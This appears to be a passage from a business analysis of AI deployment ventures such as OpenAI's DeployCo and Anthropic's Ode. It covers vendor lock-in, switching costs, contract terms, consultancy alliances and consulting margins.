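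Tests can increase or reduce the dependence. The wholesaler can check any model against its 500 old orders, because their correct answers are known. But the engineers will also have added cases that caught the first model's mistakes, and these may not catch the mistakes a second model makes. If the engineers use an OpenAI model to grade the answers, a replacement from another company also has to meet a competitor's standard for a good reply.

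Connections to simple tools, such as a price lookup, are fairly easy to move to another supplier. A platform that also stores the agents' memory, permissions and activity records is harder to replace. Virgin Atlantic's Concierge relies on OpenAI's real-time voice API, so changing suppliers could mean rebuilding how it handles speech. Staff knowledge is harder still to transfer, because employees who have spent a year learning where one model fails have to start again with the next.

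Suppose the wholesaler spends £200,000 a year on OpenAI's models and a rival offers the same service for 30% less. If switching costs £90,000 in engineering and testing, the wholesaler needs 18 months to recover the money, and by then OpenAI may have cut its prices. If the system is easy to move and switching costs only £30,000, the wholesaler recovers the money in six months and can bargain for a discount much more convincingly.

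A contract can help keep that cost down. The client should own the code, prompts, tests and records, and receive them in a form another supplier can use. The client can also require DeployCo to run the tests on at least one rival model before launch and explain its choice in writing. The contract should also specify who pays for retesting when OpenAI withdraws a model. These terms won't make DeployCo's engineers experts in Claude, so a client that hasn't yet chosen a model should get separate advice on which to use.

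Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that the real value of AI lies around the model, in a company's data, permissions, memory and workflows (Ojha, 2026, *Weekly Wrap Sheet (06/19/2026)*). Microsoft benefits from this argument because it sells products for managing these assets. The argument is still a good reason for clients to care more about owning these assets than about which model they use this year.

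According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has warned companies that AI developers are absorbing their data and know-how and will eventually compete with them. He offers Palantir as the protection. The post also describes a system OpenAI previewed in August that is meant to detect misuse without retaining customers' data. Anthropic, by contrast, had begun requiring that data from business customers using its most capable models be retained for 30 days.

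Such settings cover what passes through the model, but not what an engineer learns while working in a client's office. OpenAI says that it and DeployCo will "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. A supermarket might welcome lessons learned at a bank but be much less happy to see its own methods used at another supermarket. A confidentiality clause therefore needs to specify which parts of a system DeployCo may reuse, and for whom.

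OpenAI responds to worries about dependence by saying that its engineers can build for models that don't exist yet. If they know that the next model will read scanned forms reliably, for example, they can tell the wholesaler not to spend £50,000 on special software for scans. But if the new model comes late or disappoints, the client has waited for nothing. OpenAI's engineers also don't know in advance what Anthropic or Google will release.

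DeployCo isn't the only firm with early knowledge of OpenAI's plans. In *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), OpenAI promised four large consultancies "roadmap insight" and access to its product and research teams. DeployCo's engineers may learn more, and sooner, but a client can get some of the same knowledge from a consultancy that also installs other companies' models.

### Consultancies as partners, investors and competitors

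OpenAI already had consultancies installing its products before it agreed to buy Tomoro. In February 2026 it announced the Frontier Alliance to help companies adopt Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents. The four member firms agreed to set up dedicated, OpenAI-certified teams to work alongside OpenAI's forward deployed engineers. In May, two of the four were also among DeployCo's investors.

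| Firm | In the Frontier Alliance | Named as a DeployCo investor | Alliance work, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Yes | Yes | Strategy, redesigning how a company operates, adoption by staff |
| BCG | Yes | No | Much the same as McKinsey |
| Capgemini | Yes | Yes | Strategy, then connecting Frontier to a client's systems and data |
| Accenture | Yes | No | Much the same as Capgemini, plus long-term operation |
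| Bain & Company | No | Yes | None |

Strategy and engineering overlap more than the table suggests. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, has its own "forward-deployed teams". McKinsey's alliance announcement says it will work with OpenAI to build agents and put them into production "in weeks, not months", which is nearly what Tomoro advertised. BCG (2026) likewise offers the "build and scale expertise" of its technology unit, BCG X. A bank that wants one agent for its complaints desk could reasonably ask McKinsey, BCG and the OpenAI Deployment Company for quotes.

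If the same bank wants to replace 40 old systems and retrain 20,000 employees, Tomoro's 150 people can't do the job. A few DeployCo engineers could build the most difficult agents while a consultancy such as Accenture, which had begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its own staff by February, handles the rest. The two would have little reason to compete.

The consultancies have stressed cooperation in public. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that clients need work on technology, data, security and change management as well as great models. McKinsey called the alliance an addition to its "open ecosystem" of technology suppliers, which leaves it free to recommend other suppliers. Both firms made these statements in February, three months before DeployCo's launch, so they don't show how the firms feel about competing with it.

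Axios offered two explanations for the consultancies' investment in DeployCo. The generous one is that they will learn more about OpenAI's plans and can pass this on to clients. The cynical one is that OpenAI persuaded them to help pay for a company that will take their work. The generous explanation is weak for McKinsey and Capgemini, because OpenAI had already promised them insight into its plans, but it may fit Bain. The investment is also a hedge, because a consultancy that loses projects to DeployCo still gets a share of DeployCo's profits.

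Smaller firms have more reason to worry. Haranas (2026) reported in *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* that Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner programme, said in June there was room for "both large and small partners". She praised specialist AI companies with 100 to 150 people, which describes Tomoro almost exactly. For a firm like that, OpenAI is now a supplier, a competitor and perhaps a buyer. OpenAI did not explain in its alliance or launch announcements how it would divide customers among DeployCo, its in-house engineers and its partners.

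IBM Consulting, an alternative to DeployCo, has also become less clearly independent. Constellation Research had expected it to work independently, in contrast to DeployCo. Three months later, IBM formed its own alliance with OpenAI and brought OpenAI-trained engineers into its consulting services, as Greiner (2026) reports in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*. IBM can still install other models, but consultants tend to recommend what they know how to build.

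### Anthropic's venture and other rivals

On 4 May 2026, a week before DeployCo's launch, Anthropic announced a similar company with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. It took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Like DeployCo, it started by buying a consultancy, Fractional AI. Fractional's staff and some Anthropic engineers form its core, and Fractional's co-founders became its chief executive and chief technology officer, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026).

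| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Control | OpenAI owns a majority | Standalone company; Anthropic's share undisclosed |
| Initial money | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| First engineers | Tomoro's staff, with some on loan from OpenAI | Fractional AI's staff, with engineers from Anthropic |
| Second purchase | Northslope, agreed in July | Casper Studios, August |
| Intended clients | Organisations with complex problems, including investors' portfolio companies | Mainly mid-sized companies |
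| Models | OpenAI's | Claude first, rivals' where Claude doesn't fit |
| Consultancies among named investors | McKinsey, Bain, Capgemini | None |

Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Ode's three lead partners committed about $300 million each. If Anthropic is one of the three and every investor bought shares on the same terms, it owns about a fifth of Ode. Anthropic would get only a small part of Ode's consulting profits, but it collects the revenue whenever a client uses Claude.

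Ode's promise to use rivals' models sounds better for clients than DeployCo's position, but there are no figures on how often Ode uses them. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes the policy as using Anthropic's models "where they can", which leaves the choice to Ode's engineers.

Both ventures have raised a great deal of money relative to the size of their staff. DeployCo had about $20 million of initial investment for each of its roughly 200 staff in August. Ode had about $9 million for each of the 160 engineers Parekh reports. Dina puts Ode's count at about 100 in the same month, but excludes Casper Studios, which may explain part of the difference.

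Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) separates the work of its venture, Ode, from that of consultancies more clearly than OpenAI has. Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other partners continue to lead work for the largest enterprises, while Ode serves companies such as community banks and regional health systems, which lack the engineers to do the work themselves. Fortune (2026) nonetheless wrote in May that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. The division may not last, since nothing stops Ode from accepting bigger clients if it succeeds.

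Anthropic is also moving into Tomoro's home market. It and Hg, a London private equity firm, have agreed to back a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (2026). 财联社's *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), which cites unnamed sources, reports that the consultancy should start by the end of 2026 and will mostly serve business-software companies and other white-collar firms. Hg already has 150 AI specialists working in its portfolio companies, and the new business won't replace them. In London, the consultancy will probably compete with DeployCo for both engineers and clients.

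Google chose to recruit engineers for this work. The day after DeployCo's launch, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian announced a new team of forward deployed engineers, and a person familiar with the plan said Google would hire hundreds. Clients can now get engineers from any of the three developers, which makes it easier to compare offers but doesn't make any of the developers impartial.

### The case for installation from the top

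*The Deployment Company, Back to the 70s, Apple and Intel* (2026), an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, argues for this kind of company by comparing AI agents to mainframe computers. Executives at large companies decided to buy mainframes, which took over work such as bookkeeping without waiting for clerks to choose a new way of working. AI agents also do work in place of people, so the article predicts that executives will order their installation too. The agents need data from many departments, and only senior managers can make them all cooperate.

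McKinsey's research offers some support. It found that 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents, but only 23% were scaling one up anywhere in the business. The figures don't show that a lack of direction from the top caused this gap, because some agents may have worked badly. McKinsey also sells help with this problem.

Demand for the new ventures is better evidence, although the reports of it come from their owners. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said in October that Ode couldn't keep up with its customers. At the very least, some companies think buying a subscription isn't enough.

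Employees can also bring AI into a company before an executive decides to. BBVA's work with OpenAI began with ChatGPT Enterprise and only later grew to include custom systems. Even projects that executives start depend on junior staff. Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices, where clinicians know which paperwork wastes their time and engineers have to build around that knowledge.

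Staff have less reason to share what they know if they expect to lose their jobs. Stratechery predicts that private equity firms will buy software companies, dismiss many employees and use AI to do their work. Chief executives seem less certain. Parekh cites an EY-Parthenon survey in which the share of them expecting AI to cause significant job cuts fell from 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The mainframe comparison works best for routine tasks with written rules. When the rules aren't written down, executives can order a project to start, but they need the employees who know the rules to help finish it.

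### Margins, headcount and better models

A common objection to AI companies selling services is that consulting earns lower margins than software, because each new project needs more paid hours while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Neither DeployCo nor Ode has published its margins. The Information reported in *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* that AI developers and private equity firms were still working out how to charge clients.

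The size of the services market could make up for its thin margins. According to Fortune, companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. At a 10% margin, those six dollars would produce 60 cents of profit, the same as one dollar of software sales at a 60% margin.

An AI developer also earns money from the use of its models after the engineers leave. Suppose DeployCo charges £1 million for a project and keeps £150,000 as profit. If the client then spends £400,000 a year on OpenAI's models and half of that is profit, OpenAI makes another £1 million in profit over five years. It could therefore afford to sell the engineering at cost. DeployCo's outside investors would like that less, because they own part of the consulting business but have no stake in OpenAI's model sales. They might accept it if DeployCo received a generous share of the revenue from the systems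 it installs.

Ode wants clients to pay for results. This could raise margins, because a team that finishes in half the time would still earn the full fee. But it is hard to agree on what the team achieved. Parekh describes Ode's work for Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, on a home-camera business with features such as parcel alerts. Chamberlain now expects annual revenue of $500 million from that business by 2030, compared with a previous ceiling of $160 million. Even if that forecast comes true, some of the revenue will be due to the cameras, the advertising and Chamberlain's own staff.

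Headcount is a harder problem, and Gray's comment about demand also supports this objection. A software company can double its customers without doubling its staff, but a team of engineers can't. Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, said it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday". No consultancy has come close to that value, and the largest employ hundreds of thousands of people.

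The usual reply is that engineers can reuse their work. Ode bought Casper Studios partly because Casper sets up skills and connectors inside Anthropic's products that can spread through a whole organisation. OpenAI also turns project code into shared components and leaves much of the remaining work to consultancies. Reuse helps most when clients have similar needs. The more of its work DeployCo can standardise, the more it becomes a software company, but difficult custom projects will still need people.

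Better models could also reduce the need for engineers. In an April interview with Stratechery, Kurian described how Google's Gemini models can prepare a company's data for agents. Gemini reads the company's documents to find a modem's part number, then works out which database table lists the stock of that part. An agent can then say how many modems are left. Kurian said "we don't need humans" for this mapping. It might otherwise take an engineer weeks.

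A month later Kurian announced the new engineering team. Stratechery points out that this is consistent with his earlier position, because he had only dismissed the need for people to build a map of the data. Gemini can find the right table, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether an agent may order more modems and who is responsible if it orders 10,000 by mistake.

So far, better models seem to have created more work for engineers than they have removed. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, said in July that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large, according to 赵. Fournier has a commercial interest in saying this because his company sells engineers' services, but each improvement does make new tasks worth attempting. It can also make older custom work unnecessary, and OpenAI promises systems that improve as new models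 arrive. A client would be wise to buy such work in short stages, so that it isn't still paying engineers in 2028 for something the model can do by then.
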